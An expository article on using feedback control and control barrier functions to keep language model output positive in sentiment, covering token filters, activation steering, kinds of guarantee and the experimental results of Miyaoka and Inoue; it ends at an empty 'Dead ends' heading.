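# Feedback control of language model output: guaranteeing a property such as sentiment

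## How a language model writes and what feedback control is

Feedback control, a branch of engineering, keeps a machine within limits by measuring what it does and correcting it as it runs. A language model is a program that extends a text one small piece at a time. Since about 2023, some researchers have applied feedback control to this process. They choose a property that the finished text must have (positive sentiment is a common test case), score the text for it with a separate program, and use the score to correct the model while it writes.

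Control theory is attractive here because it comes with proofs. Given an accurate enough description of a car, an engineer can sometimes prove that a certain controller will never let it hit an obstacle. The goal is a similar proof that a text never turns negative. How useful such a proof is depends on the details of how the model produces text, starting with its generation loop.

### The writing loop

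A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, word fragments and punctuation marks from a fixed list called its vocabulary. At each step, it starts from the prefix, which is the prompt plus whatever the model has written so far. The model converts each token of the prefix into a vector, a long list of numbers, and sends these vectors through a stack of layers. For each token, a layer uses information from that token and those before it to compute a correction, which it adds to the token's vector. A token's vector after a given layer is its *activation* at that layer. No entry of an activation is labeled "sentiment", so some controllers try to estimate sentiment with a probe, a small classifier that works on activations instead of words.

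After the last layer, the model turns the final token's activation into a raw score for every token in the vocabulary. A formula known as softmax converts the raw scores into probabilities:

$$P[t] = \frac{\exp(s_t/T)}{\sum_{t'} \exp(s_{t'}/T)}$$

Here $s_t$ is the raw score of token $t$, and $T$ is the temperature, a positive number that the operator chooses. For example, if the vocabulary is only "great", "fine" and "awful", with raw scores 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities at $T = 1$ are about 67%, 24% and 9%. At $T = 0.5$, "great" rises to 87% and "awful" falls below 2%; at $T = 2$, "awful" rises to 19%. Softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so under plain sampling any continuation has some chance of appearing. To rule out a token, a controller must set its probability to zero.

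A selection rule then picks one token from the distribution. Greedy selection takes the most probable token, which makes generation deterministic. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so the same prompt can lead to different texts. The chosen token is added to the end of the prefix, and the process repeats.

Miyaoka and Inoue (2025), in *Control Barrier Function for Aligning Large Language Models*, write the loop in the form that control engineers use for any process that moves in steps:

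$$P(k) = G(x(k)), \qquad t(k) = C(P(k)), \qquad x(k+1) = x(k) \oplus t(k)$$

Here $k$ is the number of tokens added so far, $G$ is the layers and softmax together, $C$ is the selection of a token, and $\oplus$ is the appending of that token to the text, as in "It is a" $\oplus$ "nice". The last equation makes generation a discrete-time system whose state is the text $x(k)$. In control theory, a system's state is whatever determines what it does next. For a language model, that is the entire text so far, because the next token's probabilities depend on all of it.

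This state is unusual by engineering standards because it grows. A simple model of a car uses the same two numbers, position and speed, for the whole trip, while a text gets longer at every step. *What's the Magic Word?* (2023), an early control-theoretic treatment of prompting, calls this "shift-and-grow" dynamics. It also notes that each new token comes from either the controller or the model, whereas in most physical systems the control force and the system's own motion act at the same moment. The loop also has no step that deletes tokens. A driver who drifts toward the edge of the lane can steer back and undo the error, but a negative phrase stays in the prefix, and the controller can only influence what comes after it.

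### Open loop and feedback

A central heating boiler on a timer runs for the same two hours every morning, whatever the weather. This is open-loop control, because someone set the schedule in advance and the temperature of the house has no effect on it. A thermostat measures the room temperature, compares it with the chosen setting, and switches the heat on or off according to the difference. Engineers call this feedback, or closed-loop control, because the result of each action affects the next one.

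Lecture slides from the University of Illinois use a car's cruise control to show why feedback matters. A throttle angle calculated in advance can give the wrong speed because the car carries more passengers than expected, because it meets a hill or a headwind, or because nobody has a precise description of the engine and tires. A controller that acts on the difference between desired and measured speed can correct for all of these without identifying the cause. This is useful for language models because nobody has a usable description of what happens inside them either.

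FBSwiki's *Introduction*, the online companion to a control textbook, warns that feedback can make a system unstable if the loop is badly designed, and that it can carry noise from the sensor into the system. Sensor noise is probably the bigger worry with text, because the sensor is another trained model that makes its own errors.

A controller that enforces a requirement such as "the text must not turn negative" is more like a collision-avoidance system than a thermostat, which aims at a target. Miyaoka and Inoue make this comparison, with the model as the vehicle and the growing text as its path. A collision-avoidance system leaves the driver alone while the road is clear and steps in when the car heads for an obstacle. In a text controller, the state is the prefix, and the measured output is a number that says how positive the prefix is. The control input is whatever the controller may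 change. In Miyaoka and Inoue's design, that is the list of token probabilities, just before the next token is drawn.

A language model feeds every token it writes back in as input, but this isn't feedback control because nothing compares the text with a goal. In *Controllable AI*, Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026) class ordinary token-by-token generation as open loop because the model commits to one token after another without correcting for how the whole text is turning out, so early mistakes stay in and compound.

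Many attempts to influence a model are also open loop, such as putting an instruction to be cheerful at the top of the prompt, or adding the same vector to the activations at the same strength for every text. *Steering* means pushing a model toward a property with no guarantee of the result, and a constant push is its simplest form. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a paper on models that drive robots, reports that constant changes shift behavior but often spoil the task, because their strength does not adapt as the robot's surroundings change. Its method instead measures the quantity of interest, such as height, at each moment, subtracts it from a target (twice the initial height, in that case), and uses this error to compute the change to the activations.

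*Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (Nguyen, Vu and Nguyen, 2025) uses the term "feedback" more broadly than the everyday definition does. It describes popular steering methods as proportional controllers, the simplest kind of feedback controller, with the steering vector as the feedback signal. Under the everyday definition, a vector computed in advance and added to every text is open loop, even if many measurements went into computing it. A method uses feedback in the everyday sense only if its correction depends on how the current text is going.

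### The scorer

To close the loop around sentiment, one needs the equivalent of a thermometer. A *scorer* is a program that gives a text a number for how far it has the property. Miyaoka and Inoue build theirs from an existing classifier, Cardiff NLP's *Twitter-roBERTa-base for Sentiment Analysis* (2022), a small language model whose makers trained it on about 124 million tweets and then tuned it to sort texts into negative, neutral and positive. It returns three scores that add up to one. With $s_+$, $s_\pm$ and $s_-$ for the positive, neutral and negative scores, the scorer is

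$$h(x) = s_+(x) - \max\big(s_-(x),\, s_\pm(x)\big)$$

The classifier scores Cardiff NLP's example sentence, "Covid cases are increasing fast!", as 0.7236 negative, 0.2287 neutral and 0.0477 positive. The value $h$ is the positive score minus the larger of the other two, so $h = 0.0477 - 0.7236 = -0.676$. The TweetNLP software library's documentation has a tweet about Medicare and social security savings that scores 0.8018 positive, 0.1936 neutral and 0.0046 negative, so $h = 0.8018 - 0.1936 = 0.608$.

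The number $h$ ranges from −1 to 1. The text belongs to the safe set, the set of acceptable states, exactly when $h$ is zero or above, which means that no other label scores higher than "positive". Methods that use a barrier function also take the size of $h$ into account, because they limit how quickly it may fall toward zero.

A text can pass without being very positive. For example, scores of 0.40 positive, 0.35 neutral and 0.25 negative give $h = 0.05$, even though the neutral and negative scores add up to more than the positive one. The formula also treats neutral as no better than negative. A dry statement of fact with scores of 0.80 neutral and 0.10 for each of the others gets −0.70, slightly worse than the sentence about Covid. A controller that keeps $h$ above zero therefore has to keep the text positive throughout, which is a stronger requirement than keeping it from being negative.

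The classifier also learned from whole texts, as Miyaoka and Inoue point out, while a controller has to score the text at every step, even in the middle of a sentence. Its scores are therefore least reliable while the text is still being written, which is when the controller depends on them. For example, it may judge "It is a nice day." accurately and still give an unreliable score for "It is a".

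### Where a controller can act

Retraining can change a model's behavior, but it fixes the change before anyone knows what the next text will be. People can also intervene while the model runs, by changing the prompt, the activations or the token probabilities. The survey *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) calls these methods prompt engineering, latent space manipulation and decoding-time intervention.

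| Place | What the controller changes | Access it needs | How often it can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The text that the model reads before it writes | Sending text and reading the reply | Usually once per reply |
| Activations | The vectors that pass from layer to layer | Reading and overwriting the model's internals as it runs | At every layer, for every token |
| Token probabilities | The distribution between softmax and the choice of a token | The probabilities at each step, and the final say over which token goes in | Once per token |

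The choice of what to control often depends on how much access the controller has to the model. If a company returns only finished replies, an outside controller can change only the prompt. A filter on token probabilities needs access to those probabilities but not to the model's layers. Miyaoka and Inoue attach their filter to Meta's Llama 3 without reading or changing any of its parameters. Only someone who runs the model can control its activations.

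Prompts can also form a closed loop. A user who reads a reply, finds it gloomy and asks for a more cheerful one is acting as a feedback controller. Amo Alonso and Pavone call this output feedback, because the user sees only the model's output and not its internal state, and they consider it the hardest of the loops to control. A controller that acts on the activations can both read the internal state and change it.

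Prompts control a model through its input, while changes to its activations control it through its internal representations. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) compares the two methods. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) argues that changing activations can put a model into internal states that no prompt would produce. If so, success with one method tells us little about the other. For example, making a model cheerful by changing its activations doesn't show that any prompt will do the same.

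### Layers and tokens as two kinds of time

Control theory studies how things change over time, and in a language model "time" can mean at least two things. The text changes from token to token, and between one token and the next, an activation changes from layer to layer. In an example from Amo Alonso and Pavone, a booking assistant is writing "Morning or afternoon?" and is about to produce the fragment "noon". While the text stays the same, the activation goes from pointing to no particular word at layer 8 to being close to "noon" by layer 24.

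A model with 32 layers writes 30 tokens in 30 steps, and for each token the activations go through a separate sequence of 32 steps, one per layer. The same prefix gives the same activations, so chance enters only when the model draws a token. The number of layers is usually fixed by design, but a text can continue until the model or its operator stops it.

The meaning of a claim such as "the system never leaves the safe set" depends on what counts as a time step. If each step is a token, the claim covers every prefix of the finished text. If each step is a layer, it covers only the computation of a single token, and it must still be shown to hold for the next token, which the model computes from the first layer again with a longer prefix. Amo Alonso and Pavone distinguish four kinds of time step, including a full exchange between the model and its user, which is the step used in prompt-based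 control.

### Where the idea came from

Researchers were steering sentiment before they described it as control theory. CTRL, a 2019 model, was trained on texts that began with a label for domain or style, so a user could request a kind of text by supplying its label. PPLM, from the same year, left the language model unchanged and used a classifier to guide it during generation. GeDi, FUDGE and DExperts followed in 2020 and 2021, using either a classifier or a second language model to shift the odds of each next token. These methods were already closed loops, though not described that way, because they computed their corrections from the text in progress. None guaranteed that every text would have the desired property. The control-theoretic papers came later. In 2023, *What's the Magic Word?* examined which outputs a prompt can produce, and *When control meets large language models* (2026)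 also describes prompting in control terms, with tokens as the control input. In 2025, Miyaoka and Inoue adapted the mathematics of collision avoidance to language models, and Nguyen and his co-authors adapted the standard industrial controller. Amo Alonso and Pavone gathered much of this work into one framework in 2026. They note that researchers have so far designed and tested each controller at a single timescale, and that nobody has yet made several controllers work together in one model.

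## What a guarantee about generated text says

"The text will stay positive" is not yet a guarantee. It leaves open how anyone measures positivity, which model the claim is about, and what has to be true beforehand. A full guarantee is a statement with four blanks:

> [A quantity] stays within a stated limit, for [a system], provided that [conditions] hold, with [a strength].

A guarantee about generated text bounds a quantity, such as a scorer's output, for the system described in the proof. That system may be simpler than the model people actually run. Guarantees also differ in strength. The bound may hold with certainty at every step, with a stated probability, or with a stated confidence based on samples.

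Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026) specify their guarantee with unusual care in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation via Barrier Lyapunov Control*. They prove that a toxicity score stays below its threshold by a fixed margin in an idealized transformer (the design behind most language models). Its layers form one continuous flow, and the controller can adjust its first token at any moment and by any amount. The proof needs a smooth classifier, a starting state that already clears the margin, and a check that changes to the first token can still influence the last one. Real models have separate layers, round their numbers and draw tokens at random, so the guarantees are, in their words, "not about the behaviour of a deployed LLM".

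A benchmark score, by contrast, is an average over a fixed set of tests, and developers can tune a model to those tests. Amo Alonso and Pavone see certificates as a useful complement to benchmarks because a certificate comes with the conditions under which it can fail. Their further claim that a certificate doesn't depend on any particular mix of prompts holds for some proofs, but not for certificates based on samples, which depend on the prompts sampled.

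### Three strengths

Miyaoka and Inoue's sentiment filter gives a guarantee that holds with certainty at every step. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Mohandas, 2026) limits the probability that a reply breaks a rule, such as a ban on factual errors. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses people's ratings of sample replies to limit the toxicity of future ones.

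| Blank | Certain at every step | True with a stated probability | Certified from samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | The sentiment score $h$ of the text so far | The share of accepted replies that break the rule | The average human toxicity rating of the worst replies |
| System | Llama 3 with a filter on each next token | A model that samples its replies, with a test that decides whether to answer | A model with a filter on its candidate replies |
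| Conditions | The prompt scores zero or above, and some token always passes the filter | The prompt stays the same, the samples are independent, and a checker recognizes violations | Future prompts come from the same source as the rated ones |
| Strength | No exceptions | At most, say, 5% of accepted replies | For example, 95% confidence that the limit holds |

Miyaoka and Inoue's filter allows a token only if $h(x(k+1)) \ge \gamma\, h(x(k))$, where $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the operator chooses. If the prompt scores 0.5 and $\gamma$ is 0.8, the score is at least 0.4 after one token and at least 0.32 after two. In general,

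$$h(x(k)) \ge \gamma^k h(x(0)) \ge 0$$

This argument holds whatever probabilities the model assigns to tokens, so it covers every text the system can generate. But it requires that at least one token pass the filter at every step.

Miyaoka and Inoue mention that the requirement could be relaxed so that each step meets it with some probability below one. Small risks add up over a text, though. If each token has a 1% chance of breaking the requirement, regardless of the earlier tokens, a 30-token text meets it throughout only about 74% of the time ($0.99^{30}$).

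Mohandas avoids this problem by putting the limit on whole replies:

$$P(\text{violation} \mid \text{accepted}) \le \varepsilon$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, at most one in 20 accepted replies to the same prompt breaks the rule in the long run, but any given reply may break it. To test whether a prompt meets this limit, the method draws replies one at a time and counts violations until the evidence is strong enough to decide. Under the paper's bound, it takes about 1,200 replies in a row without a violation to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%. Here 5% is the limit on the risk that the next reply breaks the rule, and 95% is the confidence in the measurement of that risk.

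Chen and colleagues work with a population of prompts instead of a single one. They have people rate several candidate replies to each of many prompts. They then look for the loosest cutoff on a machine toxicity score that keeps the human-rated risk, plus an allowance for sampling error, under the limit. Their guarantee has the form

$$P_D\big(R(\hat\lambda) \le \alpha\big) \ge 1 - \delta$$

Here $D$ is the set of ratings, $\hat\lambda$ the cutoff chosen from it, $R$ the resulting risk and $\alpha$ the limit. If many teams each collected their own ratings and set $\delta$ to 0.05, at least 95% of them would get a cutoff that meets the limit. A team can't tell whether its own cutoff does. The theorem holds as the number of prompts goes to infinity, so with a small sample the 95% is approximate. The risk summarizes all prompts, so replies to one kind of prompt can be much worse than the limit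 suggests. *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) uses samples in a similar way to certify which outputs a model can reach.

A system can meet such limits and still be useless. Chen and colleagues point out that declining every prompt satisfies any risk limit. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, works out how much silence a limit requires. Suppose a system can only release or withhold a model's replies, and a share $\mu$ of those replies are bad. If it releases a share $p$ and keeps the failure rate among them to $\alpha$, the released replies contribute at most $\alpha p$ to the failures and the withheld ones at most $1-p$. So $\mu \le \alpha p + (1-p)$, which rearranges to

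$$1 - p \ge \frac{\mu - \alpha}{1 - \alpha}$$

With 24% bad replies and a 10% limit, the system has to withhold at least 15.6% of all replies. This bound doesn't apply to a filter on tokens, because it changes the text, but the changed text may read badly. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem in its ideal, which is the distribution closest to the original model's among those that always satisfy the constraint.

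### Steering and control

Cheng and Amo Alonso (2024), in *LiSeCo*, distinguish steering, which comes with no guarantee of success, from control, which formally guarantees that a model's activations or its text end up in a defined set of acceptable values. Whether the guarantee covers the activations or the text matters a lot, as their method shows.

LiSeCo uses a probe at each of many layers to predict how negative the text will be, as rated by a sentiment scorer. When a prediction falls outside a chosen range, the method changes that layer's activation just enough to bring the prediction back into range. In tests on three models, the predictions landed in the chosen range every time. Lowering the target for predicted negativity reduced the number of negative texts, but some remained even at the most extreme setting. By the paper's definitions, LiSeCo therefore controls the probes' predictions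 but only steers the text's sentiment. Cheng and Amo Alonso call control of a model's behavior "an open problem".

They also prove a condition under which control of the activations would carry over to the text. If $f_t$ is the probe after layer $t$, $\ell_{t+1}, \dots, \ell_T$ are the remaining layers and $a$ is the scorer, the condition is

$$f_t(x) = a\big(\ell_T(\cdots \ell_{t+1}(x))\big) \quad \text{for every possible activation } x$$

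The probe would have to predict exactly the score after all the remaining layers, but the sentiment probes classified only about 80% of held-out examples correctly. The formula also leaves out the random choice of a token and everything the model writes afterwards, although the score depends on the whole text.

What "control" means therefore depends on what the method controls. Miyaoka and Inoue's filter controls the score of the text itself, which is closer to the goal than a probe's prediction. But it only influences what a human reader would think of the text, without guaranteeing it.

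### Every prefix or the finished text

A collision-avoidance system has to keep a car away from obstacles at every moment, because no later correction can undo a crash. A parking system only has to end up in the parking space. For a text that is complete after $K$ tokens, the corresponding requirements are:

$$\text{never leave the safe set:} \quad h(x(k)) \ge 0 \ \text{ for every } k = 0, 1, \dots, K$$

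$$\text{end in the target set:} \quad h(x(K)) \ge 0$$

A text that never leaves the safe set also ends in it, but a text can leave the safe set and still end in it. Miyaoka and Inoue give the example "You are clumsy, but you have high aspirations!" The full sentence is encouraging, but its first three words are an insult. A filter that requires every prefix to be positive will block "clumsy", so the model can't produce this sentence.

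For sentiment, people usually care about the finished text. Someone who asks for a positive review won't mind if it admits a flaw before it praises the product. Guaranteeing that every prefix is positive rules out all such reviews. Miyaoka and Inoue relax this requirement by letting the model write several tokens before each check. Their experiment used blocks of three tokens, which would probably still rule out such a review, because the praise comes later than that.

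Some prefixes have no sentiment to measure. For example, "It is a" could become "It is a nice day" or "It is a disgrace". The scorer still gives such a prefix a score, and since $h$ is negative for neutral text, the filter may reject a harmless prefix. One could instead define a prefix's sentiment as the chance that the model will finish it positively. This definition is sensible, but that chance depends on the model as well as the words, and a classifier of finished texts does not measure it.

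The guarantee covers the score at the point where the text stops, even if the complete sentence would have scored differently. Miyaoka and Inoue allowed at most 30 new tokens per text, and one of their samples breaks off at "I've read and watched (and".

### Why valid JSON is easier

JSON is a common format for structured data with strict rules about quotes, commas and braces. A program called a parser can check exactly whether a document such as `{"mood": "good"}` is valid. Halfway through writing it, the model may have produced `{"mood": "go`, which is not valid JSON because the closing quote and brace are missing. A filter for JSON therefore requires only that every prefix be *completable*, meaning that some continuation would make it valid. The filter can use JSON's grammar to check this exactly, so it can block every token that would make a valid document impossible, and no others. The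 finished document is guaranteed to be valid if the model completes it before reaching a length limit.

The same rule would do almost nothing for sentiment because nearly every prefix has some positive continuation, as the sentence about clumsiness shows. A filter that blocked only prefixes with no positive continuation would let nearly everything through until the text was about to end.

Mohandas notes that grammar filters work only for constraints that people can write symbolically, which excludes meaning. Even for JSON, a guarantee of validity covers only the form, so `{"mood": "good"}` is still valid when it summarizes an angry review. Kotte therefore treats wrong values in JSON fields as a separate risk, and measured an average error of about 3% on one extraction dataset.

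A JSON document is valid, by definition, if it follows the grammar, so a correct parser never misclassifies one. No such set of rules defines sentiment, so the controller has to rely on the scorer alone, and the scorer can be wrong.

### From the controller to the reader

To get from a controller's guarantee to a claim such as "readers will find this text positive", one needs four premises:

1. The controlled quantity stays within its bounds.
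2. That quantity tracks the scorer's verdict on the finished text.
3. The scorer tracks human judgment.
4. The conditions of the guarantee hold in actual use.

A controller's proof usually covers only the bounds on the controlled quantity. The other premises need evidence, and how much depends on what the method controls. For a filter that scores the text directly, the controlled quantity is the scorer's output, so the main question is whether the text is complete at the last check. The gap between the controlled quantity and the final text is much wider for methods that act on activations. *BarrierSteer* (2026), which steers activations toward a learned safe region, disclaims any worst-case guarantee, partly because later layers and the choice of tokens can still produce unsafe text from an activation the classifier rates as safe.

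"Tracks" can be made precise by bounding the difference between two scores. Singh and colleagues consider a controller that runs on a smooth substitute for the real classifier. If the two scores never differ by more than $\eta$, and the controller keeps the substitute's score at least $m$ away from the limit, the real score stays at least $m - \eta$ away. With a margin of 0.3 and a difference of at most 0.1, the real score stays at least 0.2 away. This calculation needs a bound on the largest possible error, which an average accuracy of 80% does not provide. Such a bound is even harder to find for human judgment, because people's judgments vary with the setting. Chen and colleagues give the example of a sentence with a toxicity score of 0.85, which could be very toxic in a workplace conversation but acceptable in historical research.

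Often only error rates are available, and in the worst case they add up. If a probe disagrees with the scorer on 5% of texts, and the scorer disagrees with readers on 10%, as many as 15% of the texts could fail. Both rates must be measured on texts that the controlled model wrote, since a controller may favor the texts that the scorer misjudges.

Chen and colleagues set their cutoff directly against human ratings. Their theorem holds even if the machine score agrees poorly with people, although a poor score tends to cause more refusals. The guarantee depends heavily on future prompts resembling the rated ones. This kind of condition can easily fail. When Kotte applied cutoffs set on one dataset to another on which the model's error rate was above the target, the released answers missed the target in 14 of 16 cases.

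## Blocking tokens that push a score toward a limit

A controller that filters tokens can score the text directly, without a probe. Miyaoka and Inoue based theirs on the control barrier function, which engineers use to keep cars and robots away from obstacles. At each step, their controller removes every candidate token that would lower the sentiment score too far.

### The barrier condition

A car may approach a wall quickly while the wall is far off, but it has to slow down as the gap closes. A barrier function turns this into a rule. It is a number $h$ that is zero or above wherever the car is safe, and the rule limits how fast $h$ may fall. The closer $h$ is to zero, the less it may fall. For systems that move in steps, *Safety-Critical Model Predictive Control with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Function* (2020) limits the fraction of $h$ that a single step may use up. With the sentiment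 score as $h$ and one token as the step, this becomes the test in Miyaoka and Inoue's filter:

$$h(x \oplus t) \ge \gamma\, h(x), \qquad 0 \le \gamma \le 1$$

Here $\gamma$ is the fraction of the score that must remain after the step. Control papers often use $\gamma$ for the fraction that a step may lose, so a value of 0.2 in those papers corresponds to 0.8 here.

Since every step keeps at least this fraction of the score, the score after $k$ tokens is at least $\gamma^k h(x(0))$. After 30 tokens, this floor is about 0.001 of the starting score at $\gamma = 0.8$ and about a trillionth at $\gamma = 0.4$. For all but short texts, then, the floor guarantees little more than that the score isn't negative.

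The parameter $\gamma$ controls how quickly the score can drop. A score of 0.5 takes at least eight tokens to fall below 0.1 at $\gamma = 0.8$, but only two at $\gamma = 0.4$. Miyaoka and Inoue want this limit because it also blocks tokens that leave the text positive but "give the conversation a dubious tone".

At $\gamma = 0$ the condition becomes $h(x \oplus t) \ge 0$, which simply blocks negative scores. At $\gamma = 1$ the score may never fall. One sentence in the 2025 paper reverses this and equates $\gamma = 1$ with a blocklist. The first version of the work, *CBF-LLM* (Miyaoka and Inoue, 2024), correctly equates the blocklist with $\alpha = 1$, where $\alpha = 1 - \gamma$.

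### The filter

The filter goes down the model's list of possible next tokens, starting with the most probable. It appends each one to the text, runs the classifier on the result, and keeps the token if the new score meets the condition. Once it has found 30 passing tokens, it sets the probability of every other token to zero and scales up the remaining probabilities so that they sum to one. The model then draws its next token from these 30.

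For example, suppose the text so far scores 0.5 and $\gamma$ is 0.4, so that the next score must be at least 0.2. The vocabulary has only three tokens:

| Token | Probability | Score of the text with it | Result | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.60 | passes | 0.714 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.10 | blocked | 0 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.25 | passes | 0.286 |

The filter blocks B because the score would fall too far in one step, even though the text would still be positive. If the model draws C, the next limit is 0.1, and if it draws A, the next limit is 0.24. This is feedback control because the limit depends on the current score.

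There are many ways to redistribute B's probability. Miyaoka and Inoue prove that scaling up the remaining tokens in proportion changes the distribution least, as measured by KL divergence:

$$D_{KL}[Q \,\|\, P] = \sum_t Q[t] \ln \frac{Q[t]}{P[t]}$$

Here $P$ is the model's own distribution and $Q$ the filtered one. If the condition has to hold with certainty, $Q$ must give every failing token a probability of zero, so the only question is how to divide the total among the passing ones. The derivative of the sum with respect to $Q[t]$ is $\ln(Q[t]/P[t]) + 1$. At the minimum, it has to be the same for every passing token, since otherwise moving a little probability from one token to another would lower the sum. So the ratio $Q[t]/P[t]$ is also the same for all of them. If $Z$ is the total probability that the model gave to the passing tokens, the ratio must be $1/Z$ for $Q$ to sum to one.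 The sum is convex, so this is the only minimum, and its value is

$$D_{KL} = \ln \frac{1}{Z}$$

In the example, $Z = 0.7$, so the KL divergence of the filtered distribution from the original is $\ln(1/0.7) = 0.357$ nats. With $\gamma = 0$, all three tokens would pass and the divergence would be zero. With $\gamma = 1$, only A would pass and the divergence would be $\ln 2 = 0.693$ nats.

The theorem applies to deleting only the failing tokens. The version that Miyaoka and Inoue ran also drops every passing token after the 30th, which moves the distribution slightly further from the model's. The theorem also covers only a single step. Making the smallest change at each step doesn't necessarily produce the smallest change to the whole text, because exact conditioning would also weight each token by the model's chance of completing the text successfully after it. *Attention Meets Reachability*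 (2026) makes this point.

*Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to draw from the same distribution with less computation. The method draws a token from the unfiltered model, tests it, and draws again if the token fails. The first token that passes has exactly the distribution $Q$. Finding it takes $1/Z$ tests on average, or about 1.4 in the example, whereas Miyaoka and Inoue's filter runs the classifier at least 30 times per token.

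### Results on Reddit openings

Miyaoka and Inoue tested the filter on Llama 3 8B, a fairly small model, with 50 openings, each the first five tokens of a Reddit post. They picked openings that scored as positive but that the model, without the filter, had continued into a text with a negative $h$. These are hard cases, so the filter's effect on ordinary openings would probably be smaller. The model added up to 30 tokens to each opening at temperature 1, and GPT-5-mini rated the results from 0 to 10 for positiveness and naturalness. The ratings below are divided by 10.

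| $\gamma$ | Positiveness | Naturalness | Blocked tokens per text | Seconds per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.242 | 0.375 | 0 | 0.114 |
| 0.0 | 0.368 | 0.358 | 368 | 0.141 |
| 0.2 | 0.356 | 0.333 | 299 | 0.135 |
| 0.4 | 0.363 | 0.364 | 469 | 0.137 |
| 0.6 | 0.350 | 0.347 | 335 | 0.135 |
| 0.8 | 0.385 | 0.327 | 575 | 0.140 |
| 1.0 | 0.660 | 0.324 | 10,500 | 0.548 |

Every setting made the texts more positive, and $\gamma = 1$ did so by far the most. Among the settings below 1, the plain block at $\gamma = 0$, which doesn't use the barrier idea, did nearly as well as the best. Positiveness didn't rise with $\gamma$ from 0 to 0.6, and it was only slightly higher at 0.8. Miyaoka and Inoue see a trade-off between positiveness and naturalness, controlled by $\gamma$, but it is clear only at $\gamma = 1$. The differences among the lower settings are small enough to be noise, given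 50 openings and no error bars.

The ratings are also low in absolute terms. When $\gamma$ was below 1, GPT-5-mini rated the texts less than 4 out of 10 for positiveness, even though they had passed the filter at every token. This is partly because a text passes as soon as "positive" is the most likely of three labels, and partly because a classifier and a reader can disagree.

At $\gamma = 1$, the filter blocks every word that would lower the score, and the texts became strange. One that opened with "I agree with you on" ended "#god bless you, #fantastic story. #lovely #fun #easter #eaa." Once the score is high, an ordinary word such as "the" is likely to lower it a little and be blocked, which leaves words that raise the score further. The classifier was trained on tweets, which may be why those words were cheerful hashtags. The filter rejected about 350 candidates for every token it accepted,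 and generation took nearly five times as long as without a filter. At the other settings, it rejected between 10 and 20 candidates per token and added about 0.02 to 0.03 seconds.

The 2024 version gave stronger evidence for the barrier. Miyaoka and Inoue generated 100 texts from a single opening, "Everyone says you will be a good researcher in the future, but". The plain block rejected an average of 210 tokens per text, while the barrier rejected 138 at $\gamma = 0.2$ and 162 at $\gamma = 0.7$. A stricter rule can reject fewer tokens because it keeps the score further from zero. Under the plain block, the score was often just above zero, where many of the likely next words would make it negative. The later experiment, which used 50 openings, supports this only weakly. The barrier rejected fewer tokens than the plain block at $\gamma = 0.2$ and $0.6$, but more at 0.4, 0.8 and 1.

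The number of rejected tokens is a poor measure of interference. Deleting one token with a probability of 0.6 changes the text far more than deleting a hundred that the model would almost never have chosen. The quantity $\ln(1/Z)$ reflects this difference, but Miyaoka and Inoue don't report it. A filter that tested the whole vocabulary could record it at every step with almost no extra computation.

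### Three tokens at a time

To let through sentences like the one about clumsiness and high aspirations, Miyaoka and Inoue also built a version that checks several tokens at once. The unfiltered model writes a block of three tokens, and the block is kept if the text with the whole block added has a score that meets the barrier condition. The score may go below zero inside a block. Once $K$ blocks have passed, this version chooses one at random, weighted by the model's probability for each block.

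The paper compares this with blockwise best-of-$K$, an earlier method that also writes $K$ blocks but takes the one with the highest score. If all $K$ blocks are negative, best-of-$K$ continues from the least negative one. The barrier version ran at $\gamma = 0.2$ (listed as $\alpha = 0.8$ in the paper's table).

| $K$ | Method | Non-positive texts | Naturalness | Seconds per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
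| 2 | Barrier | 0.00 | 0.722 | 0.157 |
| 2 | Best-of-$K$ | 0.30 | 0.592 | 0.309 |
| 4 | Barrier | 0.00 | 0.718 | 0.333 |
| 4 | Best-of-$K$ | 0.02 | 0.695 | 0.655 |
| 5 | Barrier | 0.00 | 0.727 | 0.419 |
| 5 | Best-of-$K$ | 0.00 | 0.701 | 1.05 |

With two candidates, 30% of the best-of-$K$ texts were non-positive, while none of the barrier texts were. The same classifier probably guided the generation and counted the failures. If so, the barrier method's lack of failures only confirms that the program works as designed, because the algorithm never accepts a block that makes the text negative. It is more informative that best-of-$K$ also had no failures with five candidates, even on openings chosen because the model tends to go wrong on them.

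Even with the same $K$, the barrier version can do more work than best-of-2, because it generates blocks until two pass, while best-of-2 generates exactly two. The barrier version should therefore be slower, but its reported times are about half as long, probably because of how the two programs were written.

The barrier condition may not fully explain the method's lead over best-of-$K$ in naturalness. The model already favors likely blocks when it generates candidates, and the barrier version favors them again when it chooses among those candidates. This has roughly the effect of a lower temperature, which tends to make text smoother. Both methods also scored far above the 0.375 that the uncontrolled model got in the first experiment. Picking the more positive of two ordinary samples shouldn't make text so much more natural, so something else about the set-up or the rating probably changed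 between the experiments.

### Texts that start negative

The floor $\gamma^k h(x(0))$ keeps the score at zero or above only if the opening text already scores zero or above. Every opening in the experiments met this condition, but many real prompts, such as a customer's complaint that a parcel arrived broken, score below zero.

The barrier condition still applies when the score is below zero. If a text scores −0.5 and $\gamma$ is 0.4, the next score must be at least −0.2, and the one after that at least −0.08, so the score must improve at every step. *Shield Model Predictive Path Integral* (2023), a paper on controllers for vehicles, proves the general result that a system which starts outside the safe set and satisfies the condition converges toward it. However, for any $\gamma$ above zero, the bound stays negative, so the text's score may approach zero without the text ever entering the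 safe set.

For a negative text, the effect of $\gamma$ is also reversed. $\gamma = 1$ is the most lenient setting because it allows the score to stay at −0.5 forever. At $\gamma = 0$ the next token must raise the score to zero, and after "My parcel arrived broken" it's unlikely that any single token can. An operator could avoid the problem by scoring only the reply, but the first words of a reply give the classifier almost no evidence of sentiment.

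### Dead ends

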